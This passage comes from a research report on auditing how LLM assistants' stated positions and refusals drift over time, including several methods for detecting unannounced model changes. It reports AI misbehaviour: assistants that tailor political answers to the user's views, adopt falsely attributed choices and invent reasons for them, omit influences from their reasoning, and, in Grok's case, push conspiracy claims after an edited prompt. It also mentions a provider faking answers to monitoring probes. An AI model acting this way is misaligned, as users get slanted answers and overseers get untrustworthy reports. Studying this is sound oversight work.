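A model can also change by refusing questions it used to answer. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built AI Watchman to track refusals on over 400 social issues (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek, as well as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate service that flags harmful text. They report evidence that the system can detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. But outsiders can't always tell a new policy from a side effect of training, because both change which requests a model refuses.

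*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared two versions of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, and found that refusals and positions can change together. Timoneda wrote scripts for invented users who differed only in their politics. Each user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked about abortion, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Another model scored Grok's positions from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

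In February 2026, Grok 3 hardly ever took a position until the user pressed a second time. It then took one with 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. The positions it took followed the user's politics, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives.

In July, Grok 4.3 took a position with 62% of moderately conservative users and 32% of strongly conservative ones by the second time they pressed it. Its answers still moved towards conservatives' views, averaging 3.6 with moderate conservatives and 0.8 with strong ones. They no longer moved towards liberals' views, averaging between 3.9 and 4.7 with liberal users.

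Scoring every refusal as a neutral 5 almost hides this change, since the overall averages are then 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. Averages that leave out refusals are hard to compare because the two versions answered different groups of users. Some also rest on very few answers. For example, Grok 3 took only two positions with strongly conservative users, both scored 0. There is good evidence that whom Grok agrees with has changed, but the exact size of the change is uncertain.

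Timoneda notes that outsiders cannot tell whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of training. The new pattern fits Musk's public statements, but that does not show that anyone at xAI chose it. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can run follow-up experiments, such as rewording the question to see whether its position depended on the script. A second judge could still rescore the saved conversations.

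### Answers that depend on who is asking

Timoneda gave six current assistants the same script about abortion. OpenAI's GPT took a position with almost everyone, and its average scores ranged from 8.4 with the most liberal users to 4.8 with the most conservative. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but refused 97% of the time with everyone else. Google's Gemma refused all 900 times. If one auditor tests the old version of a model from a liberal user's account and another tests the new version from a conservative user's account, they could mistake a difference between users for a change in the model's position.

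Memory can cause such differences even when the user says nothing about politics in the current conversation. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes an audit it ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

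Asking twice in each setting allowed the researchers to subtract ordinary variation:

memory effect = (average gap between an answer with memory and one without) − (average gap between two answers in the same setting)

For example, if the first gap were 0.8 points and the second 0.7, memory would account for 0.1 points. The actual effect was about that size, or 0.12 standard deviations. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by only 0.10 standard deviations on average, but individual answers could differ much more. One Democrat in Michigan got a neutral answer with memory off, but with memory on got an answer that recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

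### ChatGPT before and after the midterms

Princeton CITP repeated the audit from 11 to 14 November with 167 users in the same states. The memory effect was still there, at 0.16 standard deviations. The estimated pull towards the user's party went from 0.10 to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), but that difference is too small to show that the pull weakened.

ChatGPT's advice on voting changed more. Each user named a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for in their state's Senate race. Before the election, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. Afterwards, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually the Democrat. Memory doesn't explain the rise, because half of the 34 came with memory off.

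The researchers had also put the questions into the past tense, so users now asked whom they "should have" voted for. ChatGPT may have made suggestions more freely because the election was over, or because it treated a question about the past as less sensitive. The researchers say they can't tell which. They could have separated the two explanations by including a past-tense question about an earlier election in the first audit, before the midterms.

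Before the vote, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. A week after the vote, none did. OpenAI may well have planned and authorised this change too, but that would not mean that anyone had authorised ChatGPT to suggest candidates. The researchers do not know how the integration works and do not claim that its removal caused the suggestions.

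The increase from 2 to 34 is probably not due to chance, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the raw counts. Each participant gave about four of these answers, so the 34 suggestions may have come from far fewer than 34 people.

### Changes under an unchanged name

The judgments in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) are closer to the parking example because some concern proposed policies. Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces to ask five chatbot set-ups from Anthropic, Google and Mistral to score 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. He did this twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September 2026.

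Most positions barely moved. On the −5 to +5 scale for the presidential actions, two answers from the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of items each day. Over the next 24 days, most set-ups moved by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points.

The main exceptions came from changes in the services. When Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface on 27 September, the chatbot's average confidence fell from about 4 to 3 out of 5, and its scores moved closer to zero. He links another change to six days on which Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training cutoff date.

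The third change shows that comparing only two dates can mislead. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral scores, and at its highest effort setting its average rating of the reforms fell from 3.85 to 3.08 out of 5. The scores returned to normal on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev was still using Opus 5. Comparing 14 and 22 September would not have revealed the change. Comparing 21 and 22 September would have shown a jump, and a reader might have concluded that the release had moved Opus 5 away from its usual positions when it had returned to them. Anthropic's published system prompt did not change during the experiment, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

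In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether models treat company founders differently. The models received a start-up pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, gender and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total. The test measured investment decisions, so it is evidence about how commercial models change but not about their stated positions.

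Only one model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name after a year. On identical prompts, the advantage for graduates of elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names disappeared. Five weeks later, the elite advantage was nearly unchanged at 0.38.

A test of all nine effects together found a significant change (*p* = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly when Facchini treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent observations. There is therefore good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weak evidence that any particular effect did. A single repeat after five weeks also provides little evidence of how much the results normally vary. Over the same five weeks, the elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to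 0.88, although the model's name and the model reported in each response stayed the same.

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can change what a model name returns. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered, for instance with new safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model. The outputs alone can't show which happened to gpt-4.1, and the 2025 records don't include the name of the model that actually answered. Both terms describe what the provider did, so neither is enough to establish whether a changed position is drift in the sense defined earlier. A provider may deliberately replace a model without choosing the new model's positions or even checking them.

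### The same bias at a different size

Facchini also compared each 2025 model with its successor. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run, but the size of the advantage depended on the model and the measure. The standardised figures below are the average difference in investment divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

| Provider | Standardised advantage, old and new model | Advantage in euros, old and new model |
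|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37, 0.34 | 12,966, 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42, 0.41 | 32,141, 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24, 0.77 | 31,421, 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23, 0.51 | 24,084, 19,691 |

Mistral's advantage in euros fell, but its standardised advantage more than doubled because the standard deviation of the amounts fell from 106,000 to 39,000 euros. DeepSeek's old model favoured elite founders mostly by giving them more money, while the new one did so mostly by funding them more often, so the gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have seen the gap shrink from 30,435 to 9,403 euros and might have reported an improvement.

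Only DeepSeek's change in the elite advantage remained significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. For three of the four providers, a year also passed between the tests of the old and new models. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day, so the passage of time can't explain any difference between them.

If positions behave like this bias, a model's successor may keep its general lean but not the exact percentage. A finding that a company's assistants have favoured parking reform in every version tested would then stay useful longer than a finding that one assistant supports it 80% of the time.

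### How long an audit result lasts

An audit describes how the model offered under a given name responded on a particular date, but people often keep using the result for much longer. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and, according to Facchini, the result counts as evidence for up to a year. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, complain that model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, give test scores without the dates of measurement. Developers routinely carry these scores over to later versions. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, warn that a profile of a model's biases may be outdated a day later.

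None of the notice periods that Facchini found in providers' documentation in October 2026 lasts a year. They range from nothing to six months.

| Company | Notice it states for generally available models | Notice it gave for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (gpt-4.1-2025-04-14) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (mistral-large-2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
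| Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months (gemini-2.0-flash) |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice stated in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case. The companies can edit the documentation that states these periods, and Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes. These findings come from public documents that one person coded with help from a language model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

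A provider can also start serving a different model under an existing name. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. It announced the change in its changelog, but the responses did not show it, so a customer who never read the changelog could have kept citing an audit of the older model.

Anthropic promises to keep a model snapshot fixed, but this promise does not cover its infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. For example, it redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can change a model's output.

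Facchini therefore recommends repeating an audit whenever the provider announces a change, instead of at fixed intervals. This helps with announced replacements but would have missed the week in which Opus 5 became more neutral, because detecting that shift requires continuing to ask the questions between announcements.

### Why the cause usually stays unknown

Researchers who use the same procedure and collect enough answers on two dates can show that the positions given under the same model name differed between those dates. Asking daily can narrow the change down to a single day. Finding the cause is harder because the news, the users and the service can all change between the two dates, and outsiders control only some of these.

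Asking both versions on the same day makes it much easier to tell whether the new version caused a change. Suppose the March version of the parking assistant supported abolition in 80% of its answers in March. In September the researcher asks both versions, and the March version supports abolition in 79% of its answers and the new version in 50%. Since she asked both on the same day, in the same words and with memory off, the switch to the new version explains nearly all of the fall. If the March version had also fallen to 50%, the new weights could not be the whole explanation, and she should look for something that affected both versions, such as a new safety filter or different search results.

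When only the provider can run a model, auditors can question an old version only while the provider still offers it. Models with public weights are easier to study because an auditor can keep a copy and question it years later, but most people use assistants whose weights are not public.

Even a successful same-day comparison shows only that switching versions changed the answers, not which difference between the versions was responsible. A new version can differ from the old one in its training text, fine-tuning and system prompt at once. It might oppose abolition because it learned from better studies of rents, because the company wanted more cautious answers, or because training for something else had a side effect. The first would be evidence of a justified revision, the second of an authorised change and the third of drift. The answers would look the same in all three cases, so telling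 the cases apart requires the company's internal records.

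## Detecting updates that nobody announced

Someone without access to a company's internal records can still find out whether something behind a model identifier has changed, and roughly when. Suppose the provider replaces the parking assistant's model in July without announcing it. The researcher's March and September entries then seem to describe one model but actually describe two. If a test had detected the change in July, she could have repeated her questions at once and recorded the change next to the answers.

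### Betting on a change in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) call this problem *Behavioral Shift Auditing* in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The auditor sends each prompt to a baseline version of the model and to the current one. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example on how offensive it is or how strongly it supports abolishing parking minimums. The test then checks whether the two versions' scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

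It does this through a series of imaginary bets. The auditor starts with one dollar. Before each new pair of answers, a small neural network that has seen only the earlier pairs assigns every possible score a value φ between −½ and ½. It learns to give higher values to scores that are more typical of the baseline. If the baseline's answer scores *b* and the current version's scores *b*′, the pair multiplies the auditor's money by

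(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / exp(ε)

where ε is the tolerance. The test reports a change if she ever reaches $20.

Suppose the tolerance is zero, and the network gives 0.2 to answers that support abolition and −0.2 to answers that oppose it. If the March version supports abolition and the September version opposes it, her money is multiplied by 1.4. In the opposite case it is multiplied by 0.6, and if the two agree it stays the same. If the model hasn't changed, the two disagreements are equally likely, so she gains nothing on average. If support has fallen from 80% to 50%, she wins on 40% of pairs and loses on 10%, and typically reaches $20 after about 36 pairs. A real test takes longer because the network first has to learn which way to bet.

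If the model has not changed, the chance that she *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. So she can look at the result after every pair and stop whenever she likes. An ordinary test at the 5% level does not allow this, because each extra look is another opportunity for a false alarm.

Richter and colleagues demonstrated the difference by applying the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to unchanged models after every 25 pairs. For two of the three models, it raised false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%), while the betting test never raised more than one (4.2%) for any model. Because these counts are so small, the theorem is much better evidence than the experiment.

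Smaller changes take more answers to detect. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 pairs, the test detected the versions of Llama 3 8B closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed only hundreds of pairs to detect larger changes. When the researchers compared translations by Llama 3 8B with those by Aya 23 8B, a model built for many languages, about 100 pairs were nearly always enough. Tests of offensiveness with a tolerance used up to 4,000 pairs.

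An auditor can set the tolerance by measuring a difference that she considers harmless. For example, changing Llama's sampling settings altered its offensiveness scores by a distance of 0.0038, so the researchers used that as a strict tolerance. The test divides the result of each bet by exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance, so that a trivial difference does not build up enough evidence to count as a change.

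The protection against false alarms still holds with a tolerance, but the test can miss more than Richter and colleagues claim. They argue that it will eventually detect any change larger than the tolerance, provided the network learns well enough. For plain answers of "support" or "oppose", their measure of distance is roughly the change in support, so a fall from 80% to 50% measures about 0.30. With the best possible bets on this fall, the auditor's money grows by only about 10% per pair in the long run, while a tolerance of 0.15 takes away about 14% per pair. Her money would therefore shrink, and the test would usually miss the fall however many answers she collected, even though the fall is twice the tolerance. This problem hardly matters with tolerances as small as 0.0038.

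The researchers tested offensiveness and translation, not stated positions. To use the method for positions, an auditor needs a reliable way to score them and a new baseline answer for every pair. Once the provider withdraws the baseline version, she can continue only until her saved answers run out. She also has to choose prompts on the right subject, because the test is not designed to find very isolated changes and could easily miss a new position on parking if most of the prompts were about other subjects.

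### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A much cheaper test uses a single token of output. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigned to the most likely first tokens of its reply. Some providers return these figures on request as *log-probabilities*, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a probability of 0.6 is returned as −0.51.

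Log-probabilities vary even when nobody has changed the model. The rounding effects described earlier shift them slightly as the batch changes, and successive requests may go to different processors. Sampling doesn't cause this variation, because the model computes log-probabilities before the software draws a token.

To deal with this, the researchers average each token's log-probability over an earlier set of replies and over a later set, then compare the two averages. The test value is the average absolute difference across tokens. If the average for "The" moves from −0.50 to −0.54 and the average for "A" from −1.20 to −1.10, the value is (0.04 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.07. To find out whether 0.07 is more than noise, they shuffle the replies between the two sets, as Neumann and colleagues did to compare checkpoints.

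To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. With ten replies in each set, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one update of the weights based on one example conversation. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, was harder for every method to detect. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights only about as much as one ordinary step.

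Across all the alterations, the test gave an altered model a higher value than an unaltered one in 91.5% of comparisons, where guessing would achieve 50%. Comparing scores on 100 algebra questions achieved 87.8%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the test may not be more sensitive, but it costs far less. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tracking costs $0.14 a year with the test and $332 with the algebra questions. The $0.14 pays for one reply an hour, so collecting a set of ten takes ten hours.

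The researchers then tracked 189 *endpoints* (models as offered by particular providers) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. No provider confirmed any of them. When they asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. The researchers found no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they reported only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller changes.

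Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also make tracking harder. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI started requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider that wanted to hide changes could recognise the letter "x" as a monitoring query and always return the same log-probabilities for it.

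### Prompts on the border between two replies

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for endpoints that return only text. The test uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely.

Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each token a score. If only two tokens are in contention, the probability of the first is

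1 / (1 + exp(−*g*/*T*))

where *g* is its lead over the second and *T* is the temperature. When the tokens are tied, *g* is zero and the probability is 0.5 at any temperature. Suppose a tiny update raises *g* to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability becomes 0.5025, which would take a huge number of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 0.99995, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens now produces only one. With an ordinary prompt, where *g* might be 1, the first token would win every time before and after the update, and the test would detect nothing.

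Rounding makes exact ties fairly common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. To find them, the researchers send thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one reply, which are called border inputs. On most endpoints, they found one within 1,500 requests. They then collect 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a baseline, and later check three new replies to each against it.

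The simplest version of the test counts a change whenever a token appears in one set of replies but not in the other. This would not work with three replies per prompt, because an unchanged model with two tied tokens would give the same one all three times in 25% of cases, and this would happen for at least one of the five prompts in 76% of checks. In their experiments, the researchers instead measured how far the shares of the tokens had moved and averaged this over the five prompts.

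At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. They gave altered models a higher value than unaltered ones in 90% of comparisons, and in 87% when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning. The next-best text-only method reached 61% at the same cost. The $2.20 pays for 15 replies an hour, so each reply costs about the same as in log-probability tracking.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, but they had excluded the more expensive models. The method may be harder to apply to today's leading assistants. It requires a very low temperature, which some newer models do not let users set, and access to the first token, which some services hide along with the model's reasoning. An auditor also has to use exactly the same temperature each time. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many providers' models behave differently at a temperature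 of zero than just above it, and that he can't explain why.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A change counted as lasting only if it persisted for at least four days, so this rule would miss a model that a provider swapped in for a weekend.

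### Comparing answers on ideological topics

The one-token tests can detect that something changed, but not whether the change affected the model's politics. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) compares full answers on a chosen topic, adapting a method that other researchers designed to test whether two services use the same system prompt.

For each experiment, they had GPT-4o write general questions that would reveal a person's outlook on religion or politics. They asked a model each question several times on each of two occasions and, like Cen and colleagues, converted every answer into numbers representing its meaning. They then averaged the numbers for each occasion and measured how similar the two averages were. For each question, a shuffling test shows how similar the averages would be by chance.

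The researchers simulated a provider steering its model by changing the system prompt. In one experiment, the altered prompt told the model to adopt a religious belief. In another, the prompt described the model as believing a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and told the model to let this belief guide its answers without mentioning it. The questions were not about the theory.

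Across GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, the method detected 444 of 454 altered prompts. It raised 5 false alarms in 196 cases where the prompt stayed the same. The Grok 4 tests used xAI's real, much longer system prompt, but they all used the same edit.

These results are impressive, but they don't show that the method detects ideology in particular. Kröger and Barkett warn that it may flag differences that don't matter. The method's original developers found that typing errors in a system prompt could produce a detectable difference, and Kröger and Barkett think such errors are unlikely to alter a model's stance on important issues. Their own experiments compared ideological edits only with no edit. Testing harmless edits as well, such as a request for shorter answers, would have shown how often the method flags changes that only affect style.

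The method could also miss some changes. Because it averages over all the questions, a shift on one question could partly cancel out an opposite shift on another.

### What each method can establish

The table compares the four methods. The sensitivity figures come from different experiments, so they do not rank the methods against one another.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Changes detected in experiments | What a positive result means |
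|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral Shift Auditing | Answers from both versions and a way to score them | About 100 to 4,000 pairs of answers | Loss of safety training; better translation | The scored behaviour changed by more than the tolerance |
| Log-probability tracking | An endpoint that returns log-probabilities | $0.14 a year for one reply an hour | One step of ordinary fine-tuning | The model or the way the provider runs it changed |
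| Border inputs | Text output, a very low temperature and a visible first token | $2.20 a year for 15 replies an hour | One step of ordinary fine-tuning, less reliably than larger changes | The model or the way the provider runs it changed |
| Ideological audit | Several full answers to each question on both dates | No published figure | 98% of deliberately biased system prompts | The answers on the topic changed, in content or only in style |

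The one-token tests cannot distinguish new weights from new processors or software. Border inputs seem to depend heavily on how a provider runs a model. If a prompt was a border input at one provider, its odds of being one at another provider of the same model were only 2.4 times those of other prompts.

Changes in infrastructure can still affect users. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Other changes are trivial. On one endpoint, log-probability tracking flagged a change in which different tokens appeared with the same probabilities as before, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts tokens into text.

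The methods are most useful together. A one-token test can run every hour at almost no cost, and if it detects a change, that is a good reason to repeat the more expensive questions about positions. Those questions are still worth asking when the test detects nothing, because these tests query an API, and a company can edit the system prompt of its chat application without affecting the API.

### Changes of model and changes of position

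A provider can replace a model without changing its behaviour much. Richter and colleagues compared translations by two unrelated models, Llama 3 70B and Aya 23 35B. They set the tolerance to the difference that adding worked examples to the prompt made to Llama's translations. In ten runs of up to 600 pairs, the test found no difference larger than that. The average quality score still rose from 0.08 to 0.12, so the tolerance was generous. Although the study tested translations rather than stated positions, a position can also stay much the same when a model is replaced. If the old parking model supported abolition in 32 of 40 answers and its replacement does so in 31, the log should record a new model and no established change of position.

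A company can change a model's stated positions by editing only the system prompt. In Kröger and Barkett's experiment with religious beliefs, GPT-4o answered the same questions with the same weights throughout. Adding an instruction to hold a religious belief changed its answers enough for the method to detect 73 of 77 such edits. An auditor therefore can't infer from identical weights that a model's stated positions are unchanged.

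In May 2025, xAI's public assistant Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. This was one of three incidents that year in which an altered prompt reached Grok's users on the social network X. The company attributed two of them to rogue employees and the other to a bad update. If a rogue employee's edit moves a model to a position that no evidence supports, the change counts as drift in this report because the company did not authorise it, even though the employee made it on purpose.

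## Whether a model's explanation of its own change can be trusted

People who cannot see a company's records can still ask the assistant why its answer changed. Suppose the researcher tells the September assistant that it rated abolishing parking minimums at 78 in March and 55 now, and asks why. It replies that recent studies describe drivers crowding into neighbouring streets. Unless the assistant has a saved note from March, its only evidence that the rating was ever 78 is what the researcher told it, even though its reply sounds like a memory. If the provider replaced the model in July, the model explaining the change did not give the first answer.

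### Reasons that justify and reasons that cause

Whether the studies are a good reason to rate the proposal lower is a separate question from whether they caused the lower rating. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason can make sense of a person's action without being why they did it. Shkolnikov (2026) applies this distinction to language models in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*.

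The researcher can check whether the studies justify the change by finding them, reading them and working out how far they should move the rating. This doesn't require access to the model. But to learn whether the studies caused the change, she needs to know what the assistant would have answered without them.

Confusing the two is most harmful when a good reason appears only after the change. In the earlier example, the assistant's credence fell to 0.44 only because a user kept insisting. If the user asks why, the assistant may cite the study that found no fall in rents. That study supports the new credence, so an auditor who accepted the explanation would record drift as a justified revision.

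### Explaining a choice that chance made

Shkolnikov set up a case in which no reason could have caused the choice. He showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and wrote the reply "DONE" for them. Every run then had the same text in its context, so nothing distinguished a run in which the model had "chosen" 3 from one in which it had "chosen" 8. When the models were asked in the next message which option they had picked, their answers ranged across all ten.

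In another version, random sampling picked an option and the software added it to the conversation as the model's choice. The model's later answers favoured that option in about 99% of continuations, and its explanations gave reasons for it. When the context contained a secret choice and a reason for it (for example, that 8 is an even number), the explanation repeated that reason. Shkolnikov gives no figures for the explanations, so the 99% applies only to the choices.

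The same thing could happen with parking. Suppose an assistant supports abolition in 65% of its answers, and today it answers "oppose". If the researcher asks why, it may mention crowded side streets. That concern might help explain why 35% of its answers are "oppose", but it can't explain why today's answer was one of them, because that was a random draw. If she asks for a reason after every answer, she will collect a plausible reason for every random flip, so she should first establish that the change is reliable.

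### Accepting a false report of an earlier choice

People, too, explain choices they never made, a phenomenon psychologists call *choice blindness*. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI replies. In 200 trials, the next page showed participants the reply they had rejected and described it as their choice. In 91% of these trials, the participant's written justification did not mention the swap. In 21%, it praised or described content that appeared only in the rejected reply.

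Wu then tested 15 models on 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose the better reply from each pair and gave its reasons. The next message, in a calm tone, named the other reply as the model's choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made it stronger. The model's first answer was still in the context, so the model could catch the error by rereading it. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%.

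The message included a request to defend the false choice, but the paper does not report separately how often models did so. In one example from a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as focused, clear and relevant after the false statement. This was the only one of the pilot's 100 false statements that the model did not catch.

Four models accepted the false statement significantly more often when their first answer gave a choice without reasons. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The abstract describes a surge "to over 50%" as if it were general, but the paper reports a rate that high only for DeepSeek-R1. Six models still caught nearly every error.

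Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In a separate test, Wu reported the model's choice correctly but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The 13 models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. So a model may correct a false report of its choice and still abandon that choice when someone objects.

The researcher's question in September is riskier than Wu's, because the March answer isn't in the context for the assistant to reread. If she misreads her notes and says the assistant gave 35 in March, it may explain a rise that never happened. She can test for this by asking about the real fall in some conversations and an invented rise in others. If the assistant explains both equally readily, its explanation of the real fall is very weak evidence about the cause.

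### Attachment to an answer shown as its own

Within a conversation, the model's earlier answer is usually visible and affects the next one. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for each of 2,000 cities. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The first answer stayed visible in half the versions and was replaced with "xx" in the rest.

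The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%, respectively. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer contained no new information about the city.

To check whether the model was simply copying the visible answer, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the substituted answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it was still using the question.

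The researchers then told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, and the difference was not significant. The effect on the latitude questions therefore depended on the answer being attributed to the model itself. This is hard to defend as good reasoning, since an answer from a similar model should be about as informative as the model's own.

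In ordinary conversations, a model may have a better reason to stick to an answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) points out that showing a model its earlier answer can add the answer, the fact that it is the model's own, and the argument for it, all together. Kumaran and colleagues showed the model only a letter. An assistant that keeps its position on parking may be giving proper weight to an argument it made earlier.

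Attachment also affects explanations for not changing. Suppose an assistant reads the rent study, keeps its credence at 0.70 and explains that the study covered too few cities. The objection may be sound, but the assistant may have kept its answer because it could see the earlier 0.70. The researcher can delete that number from the conversation and ask again. If the credence now falls to 0.50, the small number of cities was at most part of the reason the assistant stayed at 0.70.

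### Whether written reasoning discloses what influenced an answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Because it comes first, it might seem a better guide to why the model answered as it did than an explanation written afterwards. Researchers call such reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. In a common test, they plant a hint in the prompt, such as a note that an authority favours one option. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

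A model's explanation of its own change is often unreliable. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that comparison tested only hints about what the user thought. The two results are compatible, because a large improvement can still leave most hints undisclosed.

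Where the reasoning appears may also matter. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, cites a study of twelve reasoning models in which the internal reasoning acknowledged the planted influence 87.5% of the time, but the output shown to users did so only 28.6% of the time. Several entries in the paper's reference list give the author only as "Others", so these figures need checking against the original study. If the figures are right, an auditor who sees only the visible reply misses most of the disclosures.

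Reasoning can also be accurate but leave out something important. *Lie to Me* describes work that separates faithfulness from *monitorability* for this reason. In the earlier example with the mayor, the study lowered the assistant's answer by 19 points and the mayor's request lowered it by 7. If the assistant mentioned only the study, it would give the larger cause but omit the mayor's request, which is the cause an auditor most needs to know about.

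Jeripity Venkata also tested whether a model's reasoning changes when its answer does. Eight models answered 200 factual questions after seeing a document with a wrong answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. The two pieces of reasoning scored 0.784 on average for similarity in meaning, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.140 for pairs about unrelated questions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same three facts about the Japanese amateur astronomer Tsutomu Seki when it partly accepted the claim that he was a politician and when it rejected it.

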